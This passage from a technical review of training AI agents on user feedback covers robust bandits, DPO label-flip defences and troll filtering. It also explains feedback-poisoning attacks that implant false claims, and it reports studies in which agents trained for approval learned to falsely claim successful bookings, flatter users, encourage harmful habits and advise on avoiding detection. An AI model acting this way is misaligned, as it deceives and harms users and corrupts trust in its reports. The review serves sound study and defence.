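Adjusting for strictness is riskier in a deployed product. The students all judged the same translations, but each user judges answers to their own requests. If a user's scores are low because the agent handles their hard requests badly, the adjustment removes a real difference in quality. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses carelessness instead. In its method, users choose between two answers, and an estimate of each user's attentiveness is used to filter the data. This should catch people who click at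 random, but it would miss attentive users with false beliefs.

### What complaints in chat logs are worth

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, by Liu, Zhang and Choi, tests whether complaints from ordinary chatbot users improve a model. It draws on two collections of conversations. WildChat users mostly used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, while many LMSYS-Chat-1M users came to try out and compare models.

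In the hand-annotated conversations, feedback became more common as they went on. In WildChat, it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Nearly all of it was negative. Someone who gets a good answer can leave, so long conversations probably over-represent people who are still trying to get what they want, and the high rate of negative feedback doesn't mean that chatbots fail almost every time. The LMSYS conversations exaggerate the rate further because they came from an earlier study's set of conversations already known to contain feedback.

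Praise was rare and also biased. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some LMSYS users praised the model for going along with a harmful request. Such praise can be a bad training signal even when it is sincere.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They found them with an automatic detector, which caught only 36% of the messages with feedback in the fully annotated conversations. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote a new answer to each request that had drawn a complaint. In one version it was given only the request, so the complaints only identified requests the old model had handled badly. In the other it was also given the old answer and the complaint. The researchers fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give the new answers to the original requests.

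They compared these with new answers to randomly chosen requests and with KTO, which used only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short, human-written questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users, and its scores can be negative.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
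|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Good and bad labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it did worse than ignoring the complaint, and Vicuna scored lower than it had at the start. Results were similar when training on LMSYS. Using the content raised one model's MT-Bench score, made no difference to the other's, and lowered both models' scores on WildBench.

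Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. Another of their tests, in which a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer, supports this. When the reward model saw only the original WildChat request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint in view just 9% of the time. When it saw the complaint as well, the figure rose to 44%. Many of these answers suited what the user said later better than what the user had asked. Training on them teaches a model to assume preferences that the request doesn't state, such as giving a vegan recipe to everyone who asks for pasta.

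The judge may also be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) found in their revision experiments that feedback helps models fix more faults. They also asked a strong language model to compare the revisions made with and without feedback. For the larger of their two models, on answers with planted errors, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with it 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Even when only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, the judge picked it in just 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real complaints.

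This probably makes feedback look less useful than it is, but it can't easily explain why the results differ between the two benchmarks. GPT-4 judged both with the same instructions, yet using complaints raised scores on only one.

### Why self-distillation looked better

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* seems to conflict with *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, where self-distillation on similar conversations improved Qwen3-8B on every main benchmark. Several differences in method could explain the apparent conflict.

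- **The size of a mistake.** Liu and colleagues turned every detected complaint into a complete new answer for the model to imitate. If the detector had misread an ordinary request as a complaint, the model still trained on a full example. Under self-distillation, an irrelevant reply has almost no effect.
- **The model.** Qwen3 is a much newer model than Vicuna or Mistral 7B, so it can probably make better use of a reply.
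- **The choice of conversations.** Self-distillation worked best on WildFeedback's selected conversations and less well on random ones.
- **The comparison.** The self-distillation study compares each model with itself before training. By that standard, Mistral's WildBench score of 31.8 is an enormous improvement on −19.0. It looks bad only beside the 51.7 that Mistral reached without the content of the complaints.

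The last difference matters most because it means the two studies measured different effects. Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the complaint from that of a stronger model's answers, and found that the complaint made results worse on hard requests. The self-distillation study has no such comparison, so it shows only that the whole procedure helps.

The results also overlap more than the headline findings suggest. Qwen3-4B improved on general chat requests but got worse on hard ones, a milder form of the difference between the MT-Bench and WildBench results.

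### Building on complaints when praise is scarce

Fine-tuning on good examples needs praise, and chat users give little of it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, count 12% of WildFeedback's conversations as containing dissatisfaction and 5% as containing satisfaction. (They also cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users will press a feedback button or compare answers.) Their method uses the complaints as they are and has the model supply the missing good answers:

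1. Train briefly on 491 cases where a user disliked an answer and then liked the revision.
2. Take an answer that drew a complaint and mark it as rejected.
3. Have the current model write a new answer, with the complaint in view and an instruction to improve, and mark it as preferred.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, then repeat from step 2 with the updated model.

Keeping a real failure in every pair solves a problem with self-training. If the model writes both answers, they become more alike as it improves. DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so when the two are nearly identical, these effects cancel.

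The table compares DRIFT with two other methods after two rounds on about 4,000 examples each. In SPIN, the preferred answers are ones that users praised, and the rejected answers are the model's own. In iterative DPO, the model writes both answers but sees the user's complaint only when writing the preferred one.

| Method | WildBench, Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 |
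| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |

With all 11,000 complaints, DRIFT reached 51.7 and 58.3. The smaller model also won 46.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, up from 37.7%, but much of this gain came from longer answers. Its length-corrected score rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%.

The comparison between DRIFT and SPIN doesn't establish that models learn more from complaints than from praise. The logged answers came from older versions of ChatGPT. SPIN trains a newer model to prefer those answers to its own, and DRIFT does the opposite. DRIFT could therefore outperform SPIN even if the users' feedback carried no useful information. Running DRIFT with randomly chosen ChatGPT answers as the rejected ones would show whether the feedback matters.

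Two other results suggest that DRIFT's gains did not come mainly from what users wrote. DRIFT did almost as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint. It also improved both models by similar amounts on UltraFeedback, a data set with GPT-4 scores and no user complaints. DRIFT uses a complaint mainly to decide which answer to move away from, and hardly at all to decide what the right answer would have been. This may be why it avoided the WildBench losses that Liu and colleagues found.

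However, nobody checks the new answer. The theory behind DRIFT assumes that it is usually better than the one the user disliked. When the user's complaint is mistaken, the model still learns to prefer the new answer.

### Satisfied users who leave no trace

Satisfaction may be common even where praise is rare, and some of it shows in what people do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to recover it from actions such as copying an answer. They assume that a copy occurs only if the user is satisfied and also acts:

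Y = Y* · T

Y, the only visible variable, is 1 if the user copies the answer. The latent reward Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied. T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on a satisfying answer, and the probability that T is 1 is called the propensity.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers satisfy the user, and one satisfied user in ten copies. If dissatisfied users are equally inclined to copy things they like, the answers fall into four groups:

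| | Inclined to copy | Not inclined to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 6 | 54 |
| Dissatisfied | 4 | 36 |

Of the 60 satisfied users, only the 6 who are inclined to copy do so. A naive system records 6 successes and 94 failures, but 54 of those failures are satisfied users who didn't copy. Dividing the 6 successes by the propensity to copy, 0.1, gives the correct total of 60.

A reward model also needs a label for each answer. If the chance of satisfaction is s and the propensity is p, the chance that a user who didn't copy was nevertheless satisfied is:

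s(1 − p) ÷ (1 − s·p) = (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ 0.94 = 57%

The model therefore treats each uncopied answer as 57% success and 43% failure. The total is 6 + 94 × 0.57, or about 60 again.

All this depends on knowing the propensity. If the developers guess that one satisfied user in twenty copies, they get 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120 satisfied users out of 100, which reveals the mistake. If they guess one in five, they get 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 and wrongly conclude that most answers fail. The data can't reveal this mistake, because 30% satisfaction and a 20% propensity also predict six copies per 100 answers, however many answers they collect.

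Correcting copy counts with a single average propensity, the probability that a satisfied user copies an answer, can also leave answers ranked in the wrong order. Suppose 100 factual answers satisfy 60 users, one in ten of whom copies the answer, and 100 casual chat answers satisfy 80 users, one in 40 of whom does. The factual answers get six copies and the chat answers get two, so the factual answers look three times as good even though they satisfied fewer users. Dividing both counts by the same propensity keeps that ratio. The correction works only with a separate propensity for each kind of request, which gives 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 satisfied users for the factual answers and 2 ÷ 0.025 = 80 for the chat answers.

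Suhr and Artzi's inverse propensity weighting used probabilities that the system had recorded. Here the probability describes the user, and nobody has recorded it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict satisfaction and another to predict propensity. They prove that the result is unbiased if the estimated chances of belonging to each of the four groups are correct. That condition is hard to meet, because copies alone determine only the product of satisfaction and propensity. Swapping the two predictions, so that 10% of users are satisfied and 60% of those copy, still gives six expected copies. Something other than the copies must therefore determine which network predicts satisfaction and which predicts propensity.

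On three data sets, ImplicitRM nevertheless predicted satisfaction better than 15 alternatives by the main measure, R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On UltraFeedback it scored 0.52, while the best alternative scored 0.48 and treating every uncopied answer as a failure scored 0.15. When the researchers stopped the propensity network from learning, ImplicitRM's score fell to 0.39.

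But the copies were simulated. The researchers started from known preference labels and made the propensity depend on them, although in their motivating example it depends on the type of request. They also assume that a copy always means satisfaction, so someone who copies a bad answer to show a colleague would count as satisfied. A company could check its propensities by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, if the people who reply are typical.

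### When the user corrects a right answer

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the agent correctly answers Canberra. The user replies, "No, it's Sydney. I lived there for ten years."

A method that takes this reply at face value would teach the agent to avoid answering "Canberra", or even to answer "Sydney" to everyone. The user's confidence doesn't make the reply more reliable, because living in Sydney is no evidence that it is the capital. One reply is also not enough to determine whether the mistake is this user's alone or one that many people share.

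The obvious defence is to have the model check each correction against what it already knows, much as Li and colleagues' SLIFT does when it sorts the points in a reply. A good model would probably reject the correction "Sydney".

Suppose another user asks when a museum closes. The agent says six, and the user replies, "No, it's five now. I was there yesterday." This user is right, because the museum changed its hours after the model's training data ended. The two corrections look alike to the model because both contradict information that is well supported by its training data. A filter that relies only on what the model learned in training, and is strict enough to reject "Sydney", could also reject the new closing time.

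Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results suggest that this weakness is general. Their larger model judged pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed the fault. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the fault without feedback, but 72% when it would have needed the feedback. Models are thus worse at recognising a good correction when they most need one. The agent can settle both disputes by looking up the capital and the museum's current hours, and developers can delay the weight update until it has done so.

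## Feedback from users who want to corrupt the agent

The user who insisted that Sydney is the capital of Australia was sincere. Someone else could send the same reply knowing it is false, hoping the agent will repeat it to other people. Feedback is adversarial when the person giving it wants to damage the agent's training. Some of these people are bored and want to cause trouble. Others are attempting feedback poisoning, which means deliberately giving false feedback so that training changes the agent in the way they want.

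Random errors average out, but an attacker can aim every false reaction at one answer. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 reactions, of which 200 are false. If these were spread at random, they would barely matter. But suppose a question about Australia's capital drew only 100 honest reactions, 90 of them praising "Canberra". If all 200 false reactions are complaints about that answer, its approval falls from 90% to 30%, no matter how much honest feedback the agent receives on other questions.

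Theorists measure an attack by its corruption budget, C, which is the total amount by which an adversary can alter the rewards a learner sees:

C = |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_T|

Here c₁ is the change to the reward on the first turn, and so on up to turn T. Changing a reward from 1 to 0 uses one unit of C, so an adversary with C = 100 can do this 100 times. Regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action, still depends on the true rewards, so trolls' complaints do not add to the regret of an agent that pleases its honest users.

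### The damage no algorithm can avoid

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) shows that every learner can lose an amount of order C, even if it knows C in advance. Suppose one action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. On each of the first 200 turns, the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, which uses about 100 units of corruption. Both actions then appear to earn 1 half the time, so nothing the agent observes reveals which is better. Whatever the agent does, it loses 100 or more on average under at least one of the two possible assignments of the true rewards.

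Standard bandit algorithms can lose far more than this because they stop trying actions that look bad. A little corruption at the start can make them abandon the best action permanently and lose reward on every later turn. HELiX has a similar weakness because it discards hypotheses.

Gupta and colleagues propose an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse" (an arm is an action). It divides time into periods of growing length and keeps trying every action occasionally. It estimates rewards using only the previous period, so an early attack loses its influence. With K actions, corruption adds at most about K · C to the regret. For an agent that chooses among three days with C = 100, that is about 300, ignoring constant factors.

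### Giving unfamiliar situations less weight

BARBAR learns about each action separately, which is no use to an agent that rarely sees the same request twice. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, study a learner that can generalise. It describes every combination of situation and action with d numbers, such as whether the ticket matches the requested day and how much it costs. The true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, plus noise, and the agent has to learn the weights. When the agent knows C, its regret is at most of the order

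d√T + dC

ignoring constants and logarithms. The learning term, d√T, is the cost of learning from honest but noisy users. The corruption term, dC, is the cost of the attack. Both match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

With d = 10, T = 10,000 and C = 100, the learning and corruption terms are each 10 × 100 = 1,000, so the attack doubles the bound. Earlier algorithms for the same problem had a corruption term of dC√T, which would be 100,000 here. If the agent can lose at most 1 per turn, its regret can't exceed 10,000, so the older bound gives no useful guarantee.

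The improvement comes from how much weight the agent gives each reaction. A false reaction does most harm in an unfamiliar situation, where the agent has little other data to set against it. He and colleagues therefore use the weight

w = min(1, α / u), where α = √d / C

The uncertainty u is close to 1 for an entirely new situation and shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n similar examples. In the worked example, α is about 0.032, so a reaction in a new situation gets a weight of about 0.032, and one where u is 0.1 gets 0.32. Reactions get full weight once u falls below 0.032, which takes the equivalent of about 1,000 full-weight examples.

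A false reaction of size |c| can shift the agent's estimate by at most |c| · w · u, measured on the same scale as the agent's uncertainty. The weight keeps w · u at or below α, so all the false reactions together shift the estimate by at most C · α = √d. Noise in honest reactions already creates an error of order √d, so the attack only increases the agent's margin of error by a constant factor. However, the weighting also makes the agent learn more slowly from honest users in unfamiliar situations. The agent's uncertainty over all the discounted turns adds up to about d/α = C√d, and multiplying this by the margin of error, √d, gives the corruption term dC.

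This method limits the influence of everyone who asks for something unusual, without trying to identify who is lying. The first people to use the agent in a rare language would therefore have little influence initially, even if they were honest.

The bound also covers an attacker who sees the agent's action before deciding how to corrupt the reward. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the attacker must decide beforehand, the corruption term falls to √d · C, or about 316 in the example. Here C adds up the largest change planned for any action on each turn. The agent must choose its actions partly at random to get the lower term, because an attacker can predict a deterministic agent. But most feedback comes from users who have already read the agent's answer, so dC is the relevant term for it.

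Corruption does more damage when rewards occasionally take extreme values. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) extends the theory to this kind of noise. In one case it covers, where the noise can have infinite variance, the corruption term grows by a factor of T^(1/6), or about 4.6 over 10,000 turns. This matters more for rewards such as the amount a customer spends than for thumbs-up buttons, which can't produce extreme values.

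### When the attack grows with the number of users

A fixed budget of 100 becomes insignificant as an agent serves more people. But a popular product also attracts more attackers. Suppose they corrupt 1% of turns by one unit each, so that C = 0.01T. The bound on average regret per turn is then

(d√T + d · 0.01T) / T = d/√T + 0.01d

| Turns | Learning term per turn | Corruption term per turn | Total |
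|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

The bound on average regret would approach zero with honest users, but in this example it never falls below 0.1, however long the agent trains. If attackers corrupt 10% of turns, the corruption term reaches 1 per turn and the bound no longer guarantees anything. A particular agent may do much better than its bound, but the theory guarantees vanishing average regret only if the total corruption C grows more slowly than the number of turns T.

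Developers also have to guess C, since they can't know in advance how much feedback will be corrupted. If the true value is below the guess, the bound holds with the guess in place of C, but if it is higher, the guarantee no longer applies. √T is a natural guess because it makes the corruption term equal to the learning term. With this guess, the share of corrupted turns that the agent can safely tolerate shrinks as it collects more data, from 1% of 10,000 turns (100) to 0.1% of a million (1,000).

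He and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns at nearly the best possible rate from honest users, not just theirs, can fail to improve at all once C reaches the order of √T. So an agent can tolerate more corruption only if it learns more slowly when everyone is honest.

### Attacks on comparisons between two answers

Some products show users two answers and ask which is better. Theorists model this as a dueling bandit problem, in which the learner picks two actions and sees only which one won. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) assumes that an honest user prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the latent reward. The adversary sees both answers and the honest choice, then decides whether to flip that choice, and C is the total number of flips.

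Their algorithm also gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, and its regret is at most of the order

d√T/κ + dC/κ

The new quantity, κ, is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. When two answers are equally good, the slope of the usual S-shaped function is 0.25. When one is better by 4 units, honest users choose it 98% of the time and the slope is only 0.018, because improving the better answer further would hardly change how often they choose it. With d, T and C as before, dividing by 0.018 gives a total of about 113,000. The agent couldn't lose more than 80,000 even if it offered two answers that were 4 units worse than the best one on every turn. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes κ from the learning term but not from the corruption term.

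Users who mean no harm can also give persistently faulty feedback. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) considers users whose judgement improves as they get used to a system. The fault in their feedback on turn t is at most proportional to t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.75, this limit falls to a tenth of its original size after 10,000 turns, and the total fault over T turns grows no faster than T^0.75.

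Cheng and colleagues prove that even when the faults in feedback fade over time, regret can still reach the order of d · max(√T, T^ρ), the same order as known lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with the same total. They treat this only as a hint that the two problems are equally hard, because the earlier proofs cover somewhat different settings. Fading does help in one respect, because if ρ is below 1, the total fault grows more slowly than T and average regret can still approach zero, which isn't true when attackers corrupt a fixed share of turns.

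Feedback can also arrive late, as when a passenger discovers on the day of travel that a ticket is wrong. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) gives a bound of order d(√T + C + D) for comparisons that are both late and corrupted, so the delay term D is added to the corruption term C, not multiplied by it. If an adversary controls the delays, D is the square root of their total length. Delays totaling 10,000 turns would therefore add 10 × 100 = 1,000 to the bound in the running example.

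### Protecting DPO from flipped labels

DPO usually trains on a stored set of comparisons, so an attacker can choose which ones to flip before training begins. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, limit the damage without trying to find the flipped pairs. They assume a simple policy that describes each answer with a fixed list of numbers and learns one weight for each number. Let v be the list for the preferred answer minus the list for the rejected one, and let z be the value inside σ in the DPO loss. A pair's contribution to the gradient is then:

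- honest pair: β(σ(z) − 1) · v
- flipped pair: β · σ(z) · v
- difference: β · v

The difference doesn't depend on the policy's current weights, and its size is the same whichever label is true. Developers can therefore calculate before training how much harm flipping each pair's label could do. The potential harm is small when the two answers are nearly identical and large when they are very different.

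If the attacker can flip up to K pairs, the strict version of the defence removes the K pairs with the largest potential impact. A softer version gives them less weight instead. Yang and colleagues tested both on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set, after flipping 30% of the labels. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do. They measured how far each trained policy diverged from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

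When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest impact, ordinary DPO diverged by 0.155, the softer defence by 0.064 and the strict one by 0.018. This was the easiest case for the strict defence, which removes exactly the pairs that such an attacker chooses. An attack designed to steer the model towards a particular policy was much harder to stop. DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the starting policy diverged by 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it.

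The defence also throws away honest comparisons, including many between very different answers, which can be the most informative. In tests with smaller attacks, this loss could outweigh the benefit. Developers again have to guess the size of the attack, because the guarantee fails if K is too low and the defence wastes good data if K is too high. The guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, and the main experiment trained weights on 384 fixed features rather than a full language model.

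### Trolls and language models

Average regret is a poor measure of some attacks. If one request in 100,000 is about the capital of Australia, an agent that always answers "Sydney" has almost no average regret, even though the attacker has succeeded. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT showed that an ordinary user's votes can implant false claims in a language model without lowering its scores on general tests. They also cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, a large user base offers little protection.

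One defence is to judge each piece of feedback partly by who sent it. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, trained a small classifier to recognise toxic messages, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half were trolls, who gave false labels in various ways. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user.

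The researchers first trained models on part of the data and used them to predict the labels of the rest. They then compared several filters:

- The label filter removes each label that disagrees with the model's prediction.
- The user filter removes everything from users whose labels disagree too often.
- The combined filter removes the worst users, then any suspicious labels from the users who remain.
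- The blended filter scores each label using both its own agreement with the model and the average agreement of the same user's other labels.

Suppose the blended filter gives equal weight to a label's own agreement and the average agreement of the user's other labels, and removes labels that score below 0.5. If a label has an agreement of 0.4 and the user's other labels average 0.9, the filter keeps it because its score is 0.65. The same label from a user whose other labels average 0.2 scores 0.3, so the filter removes it.

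The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages, for three kinds of troll and for a group with no trolls.

| Filter | No trolls | Trolls who reverse 80% of labels | Trolls who call everything safe | Trolls who send only disguised abuse and call it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Label | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| User | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
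| Blended | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Removing whole users wasn't enough alone, partly because many trolls also gave some correct labels. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best against trolls who reversed labels or called everything safe. When trolls reversed labels, the combined filter caught 83% of their examples, but only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolls, and the rest came from honest users.

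Every filter in the table raised the error rate when trolls sent only disguised abuse. These messages contained no obvious swear words, and the data had no correctly labelled examples of the same kind to counter the trolls' labels. The user filter removed 63% of the troll examples and nothing else, yet the error rate still rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the difficult messages and one-sided labels caused the increase, but they don't fully explain it.

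They also examined conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of people's messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. In a sample of 527 messages, considering the same person's other messages made bad messages easier to detect. This supports judging users as well as messages, but they tested only detection and did not retrain the chatbot. Some of the bad messages were just off-topic or confused, so the people who wrote them were not necessarily trolls.

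### Trust, limits and review

A company could keep a trust score for each user and give trusted users more influence. The attentiveness filter in *Users as Annotators* is a recent step in this direction, but an attacker can be attentive too. An attacker could also earn trust by giving honest feedback for months, then use that trust to support a false claim. A new user with a valuable correction would have no record.

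Trust scores also tend to penalize people who disagree with the majority for good reason. The filters that Ju and colleagues tested treat disagreement with a model trained on everyone's labels as a warning sign. The museum visitor who knows the new closing time would look like a troll, and so might speakers of a minority dialect who object to a word that most users consider harmless.

Wrongly flagging honest users matters most when attackers are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of honest users. If half of 10,000 users are attackers, as in the troll experiment, it flags 4,500 attackers and 250 honest users. If only 1% are attackers, it flags 90 attackers and 495 honest users, so about 85% of the users it flags are honest.

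Limiting each person's influence doesn't require a judgement about who is honest. If one account sends all 200 complaints about "Canberra" and the company counts only one reaction per account for each answer, approval stays at 89%. But if the complaints come from 200 accounts, approval falls to 30% as before. When one person controls all those accounts, security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Identity checks make it more expensive, but they exclude people who need to stay anonymous and don't stop 200 real people who coordinate.

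*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) limits the total effect of false data, however many accounts it comes from. It considers an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts each piece of false data to the model's current state. This is a particular danger for agents that train while people use them. The method calculates an upper limit on the long-run damage from the share of data that is false and the range of values the false data can take. Developers can then choose training settings that keep this limit low.

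One such setting pulls the model's estimate towards zero. Suppose honest reactions average 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a fifth of all reactions are false scores of 1. A running average settles at 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. With a pull of strength 0.5, it settles at 0.28 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.19, closer to the honest average. Without an attack, the same pull would lower the estimate from 0.1 to 0.07. Bose and colleagues derived their limits only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, so a chatbot's developers couldn't yet use them.

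Review before training can catch attacks that get past automatic limits, but checking a random sample is inefficient. If 200 of 100,000 reactions are false, a sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them, and two complaints about "Canberra" don't look like an attack. General tests may not help either, given what the MIT researchers found. A more useful check would be to train a trial version and compare its answers with the old version's on the questions that drew feedback. A change from "Canberra" to "Sydney" would then stand out, but so would the museum's new closing time, so the reviewer would still have to check the facts.

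Ju and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that helpful users might police vandalism of a chatbot as Wikipedia's editors already do for its articles. But attackers could volunteer as reviewers too, and a vote among reviewers could overrule an honest minority.

Repeated rounds of training make poisoned feedback more dangerous, whoever reviews it. If a poisoned batch gets through and the updated model helps filter the next batch, the model may accept more false claims of the same kind. Developers could filter with an older, trusted copy of the model instead, but that copy would be more likely to reject honest corrections about recent events.

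## Agents that learn to win approval by manipulating users

Suppose an agent tries to book a Tuesday train and the booking system returns an error. If the agent reports the error, the user will probably complain. If it writes "You're booked for Tuesday", the user sincerely thanks it, because they can't see the booking system. Training on those thanks makes the agent more likely to tell the same lie again.

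This is feedback gaming, behaviour that an agent learns because it gets good feedback without serving the user. It can arise with ordinary users, such as the one trying to get to York, whereas feedback poisoning requires an attacker, such as those in *LLM Hypnosis* who vote for false claims on purpose. Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong, is one form of feedback gaming. The false booking is feedback gaming but not sycophancy, because the user hasn't expressed an opinion for the agent to agree with. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term feedback tampering for deeper and more lasting changes to what a person wants.

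Legitimate personalisation also involves treating people differently to please them. One way to tell it from gaming is to ask whether the user would still approve if they knew what the agent had done and how it turned out. The person with no ticket would not. Someone who likes short answers would, and so would the simulated student who wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, even if the teacher objected.

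### Why an agent would learn this

The argument that training on users' reactions can lead to targeted manipulation has four premises:

1. Training makes the agent better at winning approval.
2. Some behaviour wins approval without serving the user.
3. The agent sometimes behaves this way by chance, which gives training something to reinforce.
4. The agent can tell which users it works on.

An agent that can't tell users apart may still game feedback, but it has to treat everyone the same way.

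Training for approval generally increases approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that such training led users to give a chatbot heart reactions 28% more often. However, commercial agents are also trained on rewards for accuracy and safety, which may penalise manipulation. Whether agents learn to manipulate users therefore depends on how developers balance these rewards.

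Users' ratings of a chatbot don't always reflect how much it helps them. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), people shopped with the help of two chatbots. Immediately after the conversation, they rated both about equally, although one led to much worse purchases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received thumbs-ups at above-average rates. This doesn't prove that the users were worse off, because some people want to defer to an adviser and the study mostly measured the potential for harm.

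The premise about chance matters because these training methods can reinforce only what the agent does. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. Suppose developers collect 160 replies, three of which flatter the user, and train on the ten with the best ratings. If all three flattering replies make the top ten, flattery makes up about 2% of the collected replies but 30% of the training examples. If users dislike flattery and rate those replies poorly, the same process removes them.

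Users also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and many agents keep notes on them. Paid annotators are harder to target because the agent usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes larger models' greater sycophancy to their ability to infer what users already believe. This ability could also help an agent serve people better, so it is dangerous only if training rewards misusing it.

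### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues tested the argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to users simulated by a language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then trained the agent on these with KTO, which needs only individual answers marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

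| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after making the harmful choice | To play down the risks so that more users made that choice |
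| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved well almost all the time, except in some of its advice on risky choices. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more. The trained agent called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection.

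In the booking setting, one user wanted three tickets to *Hamilton* for a parents' anniversary outing. The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. This design choice may have made the agent more likely to discourage people from going, but it gave the agent no reason to claim success.

Williams and colleagues also gave a trained therapy agent a private scratchpad and told it to explain its motives there before replying. The agent almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the facts made this hard to argue. It hadn't used a scratchpad during training, so users' ratings couldn't have rewarded these justifications directly. The justifications are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced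 its answer.

### Finding the susceptible 2%

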